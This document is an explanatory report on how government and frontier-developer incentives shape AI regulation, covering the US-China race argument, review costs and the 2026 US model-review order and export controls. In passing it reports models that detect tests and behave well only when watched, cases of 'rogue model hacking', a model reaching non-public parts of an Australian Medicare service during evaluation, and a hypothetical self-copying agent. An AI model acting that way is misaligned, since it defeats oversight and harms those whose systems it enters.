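# How government and frontier AI developer incentives shape the feasibility of AI regulation

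## What do governments and frontier AI developers each want, and what makes regulation feasible?

AI regulation is the laws and official rules through which governments control how companies build, release and use artificial intelligence. Since 2023, much of the debate about it has centred on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and on the few companies that train them, known as frontier developers. Both governments and developers want to avoid a catastrophe, but they differ over how much to spend on avoiding one and how long developers should wait before releasing a new model. Those differences largely determine which rules can work.

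### Frontier models and their makers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model, able to do tasks as different as writing software, answering medical questions and operating a computer, that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. This standard rises as more capable models are released, and *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, describes the term as a "moving relative benchmark". Lawmakers tend to want a fixed threshold, and some existing rules apply only above a certain amount of training computation. That threshold has become less reliable, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that governments requested at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, because it doesn't count the improvement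 developers can now get by leting a model compute for longer while it answers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from the China-based World Internet Conference, defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold, and includes agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

Few companies can afford to compete, because training a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind led the field. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia were also building frontier models in the United States, as were DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China.

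How far behind the Chinese companies are depends on the measure. In early November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 on benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, according to Souissi's *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (2026). The gap is smaller in user votes. On the website Arena, where people choose between anonymous answers, the best-placed Chinese model ranked only 22nd later that month, but it had 1488 points to Google's 1527, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly chart on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point gap means that users would pick Google's model in about 56% of comparisons.

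Kimi K3.1 Pro also differs from its American rivals in that Moonshot lets anyone download its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model, and Moonshot cannot recall the copies.

### What regulation can consist of

Economists usually justify regulation by pointing to a market failure. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, list coordination failures, harm to outsiders, and buyers or officials who know less than the seller. They also note that regulation may suppress innovation, protect established companies from newcomers, or push activity into countries with laxer rules.

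Most real proposals for regulating frontier models combine some of five forms of regulation, including disclosure rules, testing rules and licensing. Disclosure rules require a developer to report what it has built, its safety test results and what has gone wrong since. Testing rules require someone inside or outside the company to check a model for dangerous abilities before release. Bengio and colleagues note that tests have become less reliable because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Licensing requires a developer to get the government's approval before releasing a model.

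Liability lets victims sue after a harm occurs, and the prospect of paying damages gives the developer a reason to take care. It is unclear how well this would work for AI, because a harm may be hard to trace to one design choice and responsibility is spread across the developer, the company that built an application and the user. Export controls, an old tool of security policy, restrict the transfer of goods or technology to foreigners. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied them to two of Anthropic's models, which took the models out of public use. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that US senators were negotiating in September. It combined several forms of regulation: a duty of care for AI companies, federal power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws.

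### What states want

Three interests matter most to governments when it comes to AI regulation. One is the strategic lead, a state's advantage over rival states in AI capability, usually measured in months. Donald Trump has promised to do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence", and in January 2025 he revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, which he had said hindered innovation.

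Governments also want to stop criminals, terrorists and other private actors from deliberately using AI to cause harm. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Fear of hacking prompted the US executive order of June 2026 on voluntary government access to new models. Here governments care more about who has a capability than whether it exists. A security service, for example, may want a model that finds software flaws but also want to keep it from everyone else.

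The last interest is avoiding irreversible accidents, meaning unintended harm from an AI system that nobody can repair afterwards, including lasting loss of human control. One example would be an agent that copies itself onto computers around the world faster than anyone can find and delete the copies. Governments put problems of control on their shared agenda in the declaration they issued after the Bletchley summit. There is much less evidence for this risk than for misuse. The World Internet Conference says the conditions that could trigger such a catastrophe are insufficiently understood, and Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities. By the second half of 2026, the Center for American Progress was citing numerous newly disclosed cases of "rogue model hacking". These cases fall far short of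 permanent loss of control, but they make the concern less theoretical.

RAND, an American research organisation, built a mathematical model of the race to artificial general intelligence around similar considerations. States in the model weigh the advantage of moving first against the dangers of uncontrolled AI and of non-experts making weapons of mass destruction. RAND also counts the danger of instability between great powers, which could escalate into war and which pursuing a strategic lead may itself create.

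Scientists sort the dangers differently. The *International AI Safety Report* has three classes of risk:

- malicious use, which covers fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons;
- malfunctions, which run from everyday unreliability to loss of control;
- systemic risks, which arise from wide deployment, such as lost jobs and weakened human judgement.

Non-state misuse is a form of malicious use, which also includes misuse by attackers linked to states. Irreversible accidents are the most extreme malfunctions. None of the three state interests corresponds to systemic risks, and the strategic lead is an ambition, so it doesn't appear in lists of risks. A regulator whose mandate (the aims, coverage and powers that a law gives it) followed only the security interests would therefore do little about employment or people's growing reliance on chatbots.

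### What companies want

Frontier developers want profit, and the sums at stake are large. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put annualized revenue in November 2026 at $81 billion for Anthropic and about $70 billion for OpenAI. He put their commitments to pay for computing power at $895 billion and $750 billion, roughly eleven times annualized revenue in each case. The payments presumably stretch over many years, but the companies can meet them only if sales keep growing, and sales depend on new models.

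Developers also want to deploy models soon after finishing them. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the US government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, began his announcement with the words "Bad news". The administration had cleared a broad launch by 8 July, after a wait of about twelve days.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes how a company that first reaches transformative capabilities in-house gains compounding advantages, because its researchers work faster with the model. If so, a developer has reason to hurry even when it has nothing to sell.

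### Why both can fear an accident and budget differently

An externality is a harm that falls on people other than those whose decisions cause it. When someone uses an image generator to make fake intimate pictures, the victim suffers but the developer loses little money. The same is true of large accidents.

Suppose a hypothetical developer is worth $1 trillion, and an accident would wipe out the company and cost everyone else another $19 trillion. A $5 billion safety measure would lower the chance of the accident by a tenth of a percentage point. To the company's owners, that reduction is worth a thousandth of $1 trillion, or $1 billion. Even though they sincerely fear the accident, they wouldn't pay more than that, because they can lose only the value of their company. To society as a whole, the reduction is worth a thousandth of $20 trillion, or $20 billion, so a government that counts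 the whole loss would require the measure.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous respondent wrote that developers could earn trillions from AI able to automate the economy, but no court would hold them liable after human extinction. The respondent described this as "privatized profits but socialized harms", which pushes every developer to rush and to spend too little on safety. Competition adds to this pressure, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not.

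The market gives developers some incentive to make their models safe. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, grant that developers have strong reasons to avoid disasters that would ruin their reputations and lead to regulation. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes another incentive. Businesses that build products on an AI model bear costs when it behaves unsafely, so they will pay more for a safer one, and the developer can profit by making it safer. In the paper's economic model, competition among those businesses generally raises the developer's investment in safety. This seems right for harms that customers notice. But a bank that buys a customer-service model has little reason to pay extra to prevent a stranger from using the same model to design a pathogen.

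Governments have an externality problem too, because a state that races ahead puts foreigners at risk as well as its own citizens. It may skip precautions if it thinks its rivals are skipping them. In the example above, a government might also refuse the safety measure if it expected to lose the strategic lead by adopting it. Jackson (2026) disputes this reasoning in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, arguing that a nation's gain from AI is what remains after subtracting the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption.

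### Neither side is a single actor

Different parts of a government want different things. Security agencies tend to care about misuse and rivals, and they prefer secrecy. Economic ministries care about investment and exports. Legislatures answer to voters and guard their own authority. For example, several US senators wrote to the administration to ask what was in its framework for reviewing frontier models, which the White House had declined to publish. Legislators also disagree with one another. The Senate draft would let the federal government block models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a House draft from one Democrat and one Republican would suspend state AI laws for three years, a form of preemption (the displacement of state law by federal law), and that a safety group complained the draft did too little about advanced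 AI.

Companies differ at least as much. Google and Meta are listed companies that can pay for AI out of advertising revenue. OpenAI is still private and needs investors to believe in its growth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) mentions Safe Superintelligence Inc. as a developer that does not prioritize external deployment, and adds that some developers may see a short-term advantage in cutting corners. Developers' safety records vary accordingly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine developers in July, giving Anthropic the highest grade, a C+, and failing xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

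Publishers of open weights and companies that sell access to their models have conflicting interests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that if open models stay close enough to the frontier at a fraction of the cost, the leading companies' profit margins could collapse. The same rule would also affect the two groups differently. For example, a duty to monitor users would be a nuisance for a company that runs its model on its own servers, but nearly impossible to meet for one that has released the weights.

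### Four tests of feasibility

A regulation counts as feasible here if it can win political support, rests on legal authority, uses information the regulator can get, and can be enforced by the regulator. A regulation can meet all four conditions and still be useless. This is a working definition, and other frameworks use different criteria. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), for instance, scores a policy's incentives on a five-step scale, from contradictory to fully compatible with its aims.

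Political support means enough backing to adopt a rule and keep it. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, even though large technology companies had reason to support the ban. Such lopsided votes are rare, and more often a few companies with a great deal at stake push harder than a vaguely concerned public. This imbalance is one cause of regulatory capture, in which regulation is shaped to favor the industry it regulates.

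Legal authority means that some law gives the regulator the power it uses. The June 2026 executive order expressly ruled out its use as a basis for mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic, and OpenAI's limited launch followed. The Center for American Progress concludes that the government now runs a de facto licensing system, in which developers need its approval to release a model although no law requires it. Companies may go along with this for a while, but without a statute, the next administration can drop the system, and a court may stop it sooner.

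Developers hold most of the information that regulators need. Their best internal systems are more capable than the ones they sell, so outsiders learn late what the most advanced systems can do. A regulator would need to know how a company uses these internal systems, how they performed in evaluations and what incidents occurred, but some of that information is a legitimate trade secret. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* treats the tension between oversight and secrecy as a conflict that would remain even if both sides acted in good faith.

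To enforce AI rules, a regulator needs something it can see and withhold. Computing power is the usual candidate because, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), it can be detected, withheld and measured in ways that a model's abilities and training data cannot. Staff and procedures matter as much as control over compute. In the World Internet Conference's review of 24 countries, most had reasonable institutions but were weaker at evaluation, verification and accountability, and fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

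A rule may also pass different tests at different times. Carvão and colleagues cite the Collingridge dilemma, in which governments can change a technology's course early on but don't yet know its effects, and by the time they do, changing course has become difficult. Political support for AI rules may well arrive suddenly, after an incident, while expertise and legal powers take years to build. Winter and Bullock therefore want governments to start now on the parts that take longest, with reporting duties, whistleblower protection and legal definitions that officials can update quickly, and to leave heavier rules until the need for them is clear.

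## Does regulation cost a country its strategic lead?

Many officials who accept that frontier AI is dangerous still oppose rules at home because they expect a rival state to keep developing it while their own companies wait. How much they should worry depends mainly on what a rule delays. Checking a finished model before its public release does little to shrink a country's lead, but stopping companies from training their next model can shrink it much more, unless the rival slows down too.

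### The case against rules at home

In January 2025 David Sacks, then Donald Trump's adviser on AI, complained that Joe Biden's executive order hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". Later that year the US senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing on "Winning the AI Race", wanted America to out-innovate China rather than "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects these statements and similar ones from companies. OpenAI told the government that state AI laws could weaken national security, and Google asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models.

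Trump has since taken a firmer position. In September 2026, two days after several AI executives called for a slowdown, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). He then posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Boak reports in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

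Koonin's (2026) working paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, *Regulating AI Development*, makes the argument more carefully. The state with the best AI gains an advantage in intelligence gathering, cyber operations, autonomous systems, military planning and logistics. A law binds only the companies within its reach, and no inspector can confirm that a rival state holds its own laboratories to similar rules. Rules that slow American companies therefore change who gets dangerous capabilities first without preventing their development, and the new leader may be a government that no court or voter can hold to account. Koonin calls regulation of this kind "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution". If a frontier model helps its developer build the next one, a month lost this year could also become several months later.

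This version of the argument already includes the claim that AI is dangerous, so pointing to the dangers doesn't rebut it. But it applies only to rules that slow development more at home than abroad.

People who believe that countries are racing to lead in AI can still support regulation. In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Congress that a pause in American development would hand power to adversaries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a pause and says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, but he now wants legislation that limits the speed of frontier development. He would keep export controls to protect the lead while seeking coordination with China on safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman has moved in the same direction. In 2024 he said that the United States had to lead because its adversaries would use the technology. Boak reports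 that in September 2026 Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

### Three assumptions behind the race argument

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, asks whether giving up regulation serves national security. He argues that it does only if three things are true: a period of faster, unregulated development produces a lasting lead, oversight slows developers enough to matter, and being first adds more security than unregulated development takes away.

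Abiri cites Stanford University's AI Index as evidence against a lasting lead. On Chatbot Arena (now Arena), the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes the convergence to falling costs, openly published models, leaks and researchers who change employers. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about $6 million training a model comparable to one of OpenAI's, though he concedes that the whole project probably cost far more.

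The figures are weaker evidence than they appear. When two models both approach full marks on a test, the gap between their scores must shrink, whatever their real abilities. The Arena gap has also stopped closing. The best American and Chinese models were 39 points apart in November 2026, a gap of about 2.6 per cent, which is slightly larger than in February 2025.

A country can also keep its lead while its capabilities spread to rivals. If Chinese companies matched every American advance after seven months, the United States would always be seven months ahead. Abiri's evidence counts against the hope, which he sums up as "win first, tidy up later", that a short sprint will produce a permanent lead. Even if he is right, a lead of a few months could be very useful to an intelligence agency looking for flaws in a rival's software.

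Abiri relies largely on evidence from other industries to assess the costs of oversight. Britain's financial regulator runs a sandbox, a scheme for supervised trials of new products. The scheme cut the usual time to authorisation by 40 per cent, and companies that completed their trials attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Abiri also follows the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's lag in technology mainly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets, and much less on digital regulation.

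Some of this evidence supports a narrower claim than Abiri draws from it. The sandbox companies may already have been stronger than their peers, since the regulator chose which ones to admit. The drug figures show that a regulator with fixed deadlines and more money works faster than one without, but a review of 9.9 months would still outlast a six-month lead. Abiri cites a survey in which 57 per cent of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth, but the survey was about digital assets, not AI. In a game-theoretic model he cites, strict rules are preferable when foreign competition is intense, but the outcome measured is consumer welfare, not national power.

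Abiri's most direct example from AI is evidence against his argument. Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, for roughly six months while they completed a mandatory security assessment. Abiri cites this to show that China regulates too, which is true, but six months is a serious delay. He also has evidence that delays shrink with practice. Once officials had standardised the paperwork, most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks, and by March 2025 companies had registered 346 generative AI services. He grants that bad rules can be expensive. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking law after the 2008 financial crisis, raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year.

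Security matters most, and Abiri discusses the threats in the order he expects them. Forged images, cloned voices and automated phishing are already here. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed share prices down. Tamper-evident labels that record where a file came from, duties to disclose how platforms rank content, and legal liability would all help, but companies have little reason to bear the cost unless the law makes them. Biological weapons come next, as models begin to give non-experts step-by-step help in making them. Governments could respond with screening of DNA orders and risk evaluations of models. The most distant threat is AI systems that nobody fully controls, which states racing each other have reason to deploy too early.

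Abiri makes a good case for those particular rules, but most of them barely slow frontier development. Labeling images, for example, takes no training time. A country could adopt all of these rules and still worry about a law that delays training. Abiri also never compares the security a country would lose through months of delay with the security it would gain from safeguards. He does refute the cruder claim that every safety rule helps a rival, because some rules stop criminals and foreign agents from using a country's own models against it.

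### Can a government regulate development at all?

Koonin doubts that governments could restrain frontier development even if they wanted to. He distinguishes this from regulating the use of AI in fields such as hiring, lending and medicine, which he considers feasible and already under way. He thinks development is harder to regulate because restraint is difficult to verify, states follow their own interests, and the benefits of AI are too great to forgo.

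A limit on the size of data centres would be easier to verify than a limit on the pace of training. A leading system needs tens of thousands of specialised chips in data centres whose power supply and cooling are hard to hide, but an observer could not easily tell whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Koonin argues that training leaves no trace comparable to the reactors, enrichment plants and uranium that nuclear inspectors can look for, because the chips are on general sale. In Koonin's example, training a model with 70 billion parameters on rented computers looks from outside like running a weather forecast. However, a model of that size was well behind the frontier by 2026.

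Koonin's point gets stronger as a capability gets older. Abiri cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, fell by 70 per cent a year over the next two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $500 million today would cost about $4 million in four years. Many more people could afford it, and inspectors would be much less likely to notice it. This all concerns checks on foreign states, however, and Koonin accepts that a government can send inspectors into a company's offices inside its own borders.

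He also expects states to abandon any agreement that requires large sacrifices. Countries kept emitting after signing a series of climate treaties, and an AI agreement would require them to give up military strength as well as money. He expects democracies to comply visibly and authoritarian states to comply only when it suits them. The climate comparison is imperfect because a country's emissions spread over the whole planet, whereas an AI system that escapes its developer's control may well do its first damage at home, which gives even a selfish government some reason to be careful. Beijing also imposed its security assessments without any treaty, which doesn't fit the view that only democracies slow their companies down.

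Koonin's last reason is political. While nuclear restraint meant forgoing bombs, restraint in AI means forgoing better cancer diagnosis, new drugs and higher crop yields, and he thinks too many people gain from those for any government to maintain restraint for long. This seems right about a permanent halt but less convincing about a delay. People want new medicines too, yet for decades they have tolerated waiting for governments to approve them.

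Koonin adds that a laboratory could escape supervision by moving abroad, dispersing its work or publishing its weights. That is plausible for a small company, but a frontier developer would have to find another country with enough chips and electricity, get permission to take its technology there, and still follow American rules if it wanted American customers. If it published its weights, it would give away the product it has to sell to pay for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing power. Anthropic stayed in the United States even after the export controls of June 2026.

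Koonin's recommendations are milder than his diagnosis. He would require frontier developers in the United States to keep records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to open them to a government body that could require fixes before a problem became a crisis. These requirements would be regulation of development in the ordinary sense, though Koonin opposes requiring approval before release. He also says domestic oversight cannot limit what the rest of the world builds, which is hard to dispute, but a government may still want to know what its own companies are doing.

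### How far ahead is the United States?

Published Chinese models are months behind American ones. Benchmark scores and user votes are hard to convert into time, but Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one scale, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The true gap may be larger because American developers keep their strongest systems in-house for a while.

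The gap in chips appears to be wider. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip Chinese companies could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The H200 went on sale in 2024 and Nvidia has since released faster generations, so the best chip these companies can legally buy is about two years old. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s as they tried to build their own chips. He also said they were "probably many years behind", but he is an interested party and gave no measurement.

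Data centres are harder to compare. The tenfold American advantage in computing infrastructure that Abiri cites comes from a RAND commentary of May 2025. A count of the machines inside China also leaves out the computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The Commerce Department acted to limit this on 16 November 2026, with new restrictions that cover chips in overseas data centres.

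American companies' very large advantage in hardware has thus produced a modest lead in published models. A month's delay from regulation would take away a sizeable part of that seven-month lead, but safety rules for developers do not reduce the advantage in chips, which would help the United States make up the lost time.

### What a 30-day review costs

Suppose one country leads its rival by 180 days. Developers in both countries take 180 days to produce each new generation of models, and the leading country's government wants 30 days to examine each one.

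If the review delays only release, the developer can start on its next model the day it submits the last one, and its researchers can use the submitted model during the review. The lead in capability stays at 180 days however many times the government repeats the review. The costs are commercial. A developer with annual revenue of $80 billion that expects a new model to raise sales by a tenth loses about $660 million by waiting 30 days. Hospitals and businesses also get the model a month later. The delay may hold back the rival too, because its developers can't imitate the model until they can use it.

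If the developer may not start training the next model until the review ends, each generation takes 210 days instead of 180. The lead falls to 150 days after the first review, 90 after the third and nothing after the sixth, about three and a half years from the start. It could vanish sooner if each new model speeds up research on the next. If the rival government imposes the same wait, the lead doesn't shrink.

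Real rules can fall between these cases. If a developer couldn't use its new model internally during the review, its research would slow even while training continued.

Reviewing only finished models does nothing to prevent accidents before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. To prevent such accidents, a regulator has to see what happens inside the company during development. It can do so without stopping work, because records, inspections and incident reports take up staff time but don't add a month to each model generation.

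### How a state's position changes its interest

The United States leads in AI and readily regulates it when the rules hurt its rival. Nvidia expected one round of export restrictions to remove $8 billion of sales from a single quarter, and the government accepted that loss. The government is much less willing to slow its own developers. Koonin notes that Trump withdrew a draft executive order, saying he didn't want to get in the way of American leadership, and that the June 2026 order on voluntary access to models was a reduced version of that draft. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (September 2026), Garekar judged major safety legislation unlikely before a serious incident.

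China is trying to catch up, and its government also wants to control what citizens read. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to file details of their algorithms, undergo security assessments and respect "core socialist values". Regulators dropped a general licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand for accuracy from the draft, which Abiri takes as a sign that Beijing did not want to hold its companies back. The rules cover services offered to the public, so they can delay a model's release but do not restrict its training and testing before then. A country that is behind has little to gain from a limit that would keep every country at its current level, and China opposes any international framework that might contain its progress. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, a Chinese vice minister insisted that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI.

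The European Union has no lead to protect, because the strongest developers are American and Chinese. Its AI Act of 2024 created duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess borrowers, and many of these duties were to apply from August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover. The European Commission had argued that companies needed more time because the technical standards weren't ready, and it also wanted to make European business more competitive.

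Postponing the high-risk duties seems unlikely to produce a European frontier model, because those duties fall mainly on particular uses of AI. The EU postponed the rules that Koonin considers feasible but kept its duties for developers of general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Koonin would expect the reverse, but this makes sense for a large market without frontier developers of its own. The EU can regulate foreign companies with little harm to its own industry as long as they keep selling there. Altman suggested in 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply.

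Britain has chosen to study AI models rather than license them. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests frontier models with the developers' agreement, sometimes before release. In 2025 ministers delayed a general AI bill, and Abiri reports that they feared scaring off investment. Testing does not slow British companies, and it gives a middle-sized country expertise that other governments want. But developers can refuse access, and the institute cannot stop a release.

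### Agreements between rivals

In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Both governments confirmed the agreement, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In the statements included in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese State Council used "AI". Some commentators have likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report. EconoTimes found that, by mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what either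 side should do after a warning.

Bessent expected the dialogue to go further, and before the next summit, held in Shenzhen, he said the two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the summit, he announced in an interview that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, AsiaOne reports, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead.

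None of these commitments requires either country to develop AI more slowly, which is probably why both could accept them. Koonin's account of self-interest predicts this, and he recommends narrow agreements, for example on AI-designed biological weapons and on attacks against nuclear command systems. The exchange of testing methods may matter most for domestic regulation. If both countries tested models in similar ways before release, American developers could no longer complain that only they had to wait. Trump may not want to go that far. At the September summit, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

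*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues for a harsher kind of stability, in which the threat of sabotage deters great powers from building AI that could give them lasting dominance. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect a great power to spy on a rival's attempt, then sabotage its training runs with cyberattacks and, if that failed, perhaps bomb its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They would also try to keep AI chips and model weights away from terrorists and make more chips at home.

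If the threat of attack works, a long lead is worth less than proponents of the race argument assume, because rivals would attack before the leader could make it decisive. A country would then lose less by regulating. But the threat depends on seeing what the other side is doing, which Koonin thinks is close to impossible. Governments would also struggle to agree on which training run goes too far, because progress comes in small steps. And a developer with a copy of its weights elsewhere could resume work after losing a data centre.

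Sabotage would also make ordinary failures look suspicious. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack shared criteria for reporting incidents and could mistake a technical event for an attack. A hotline would help in such a moment only if both governments had already agreed what to report and whom to call.

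## How did fear of misuse lead the US government to review new models?

In the summer of 2026, an administration that had promised not to slow American developers forced Anthropic to take two models off the market for nineteen days and had OpenAI hold back its next release. Officials mainly feared that hackers would use such models to break into computer networks. Congress had passed no law on the matter, so the government combined an executive order that made reviews voluntary with export controls written for other purposes. No developer refused, so it is unknown how the government would have responded to a refusal.

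### Why misuse is the easiest risk to act on

Governments already use police, prosecutors and intelligence agencies to stop hackers, and AI gives hackers better tools without making them a new kind of enemy. In his June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump told the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. He listed decades-old laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud, which prosecutors cannot use to charge an AI system that has escaped its developer's control.

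The harm is also easy to imagine without a theory of superintelligence. Trump's order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as places that need better cyber defences, and officials can picture a cyberattack shutting down the computers at one of them.

Hacking ability can also be measured. Britain's AI Security Institute gives models hacking tasks, notes how long each would take a human expert, and works out the length of the longest tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. At the faster rate, the length grows almost sixfold in a year. The risk of losing control of a model is harder to test,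 partly because the model may detect the test and behave well.

These differences affected what the government chose to review. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes a shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protection from cyberattacks. Officials test models for cyber capabilities under the order, but it sets up no test for biological weapons or loss of control.

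### From Mythos Preview to Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model could find and exploit flaws in software. The announcement caused alarm in Washington, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute supported Anthropic's caution. The institute had built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

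The US government could already test many new models before release. Tom's Hardware reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give early access to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic dated from 2024. The centre had completed more than 40 assessments. Some officials wanted to go further. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting models "just like an FDA drug", according to a Just Security article.

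The White House drafted an order with a 90-day review, but Trump withdrew it in May, hours before he was due to sign it. Tech Jack Solutions dates the withdrawal to 21 May and describes the review as mandatory, though other accounts suggest that it was already voluntary. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which limited the review to 30 days. Press reports treated the shorter period as critical to winning over sceptical companies, according to another Just Security article, *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*. In the earlier example of a developer with $80 billion in annual revenue, a 90-day wait would cost nearly $2 billion, compared with about $660 million for 30 days.

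Under the order, officials develop a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities and set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, decides whether a model is above the threshold and so counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days. After that, the model goes to "trusted partners", organisations that the developer and the government choose together, so they can strengthen their defences before its wider release.

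The 30 days end when the trusted partners, rather than the public, get the model. Just Security points out that the order doesn't limit how long the partners can have it to themselves, so a model could in principle stay with them indefinitely.

Trump also disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. He cited no statute for the review, only his general authority under the Constitution and laws of the United States. Under another clause, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that handed over its model could not sue to hold the government to its 30 days.

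### The export controls on Anthropic

Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals, both in the United States and abroad, access to Claude Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a brief by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that is suing the government for records. Anthropic withdrew both models from all users, presumably because it could not quickly check everyone's nationality.

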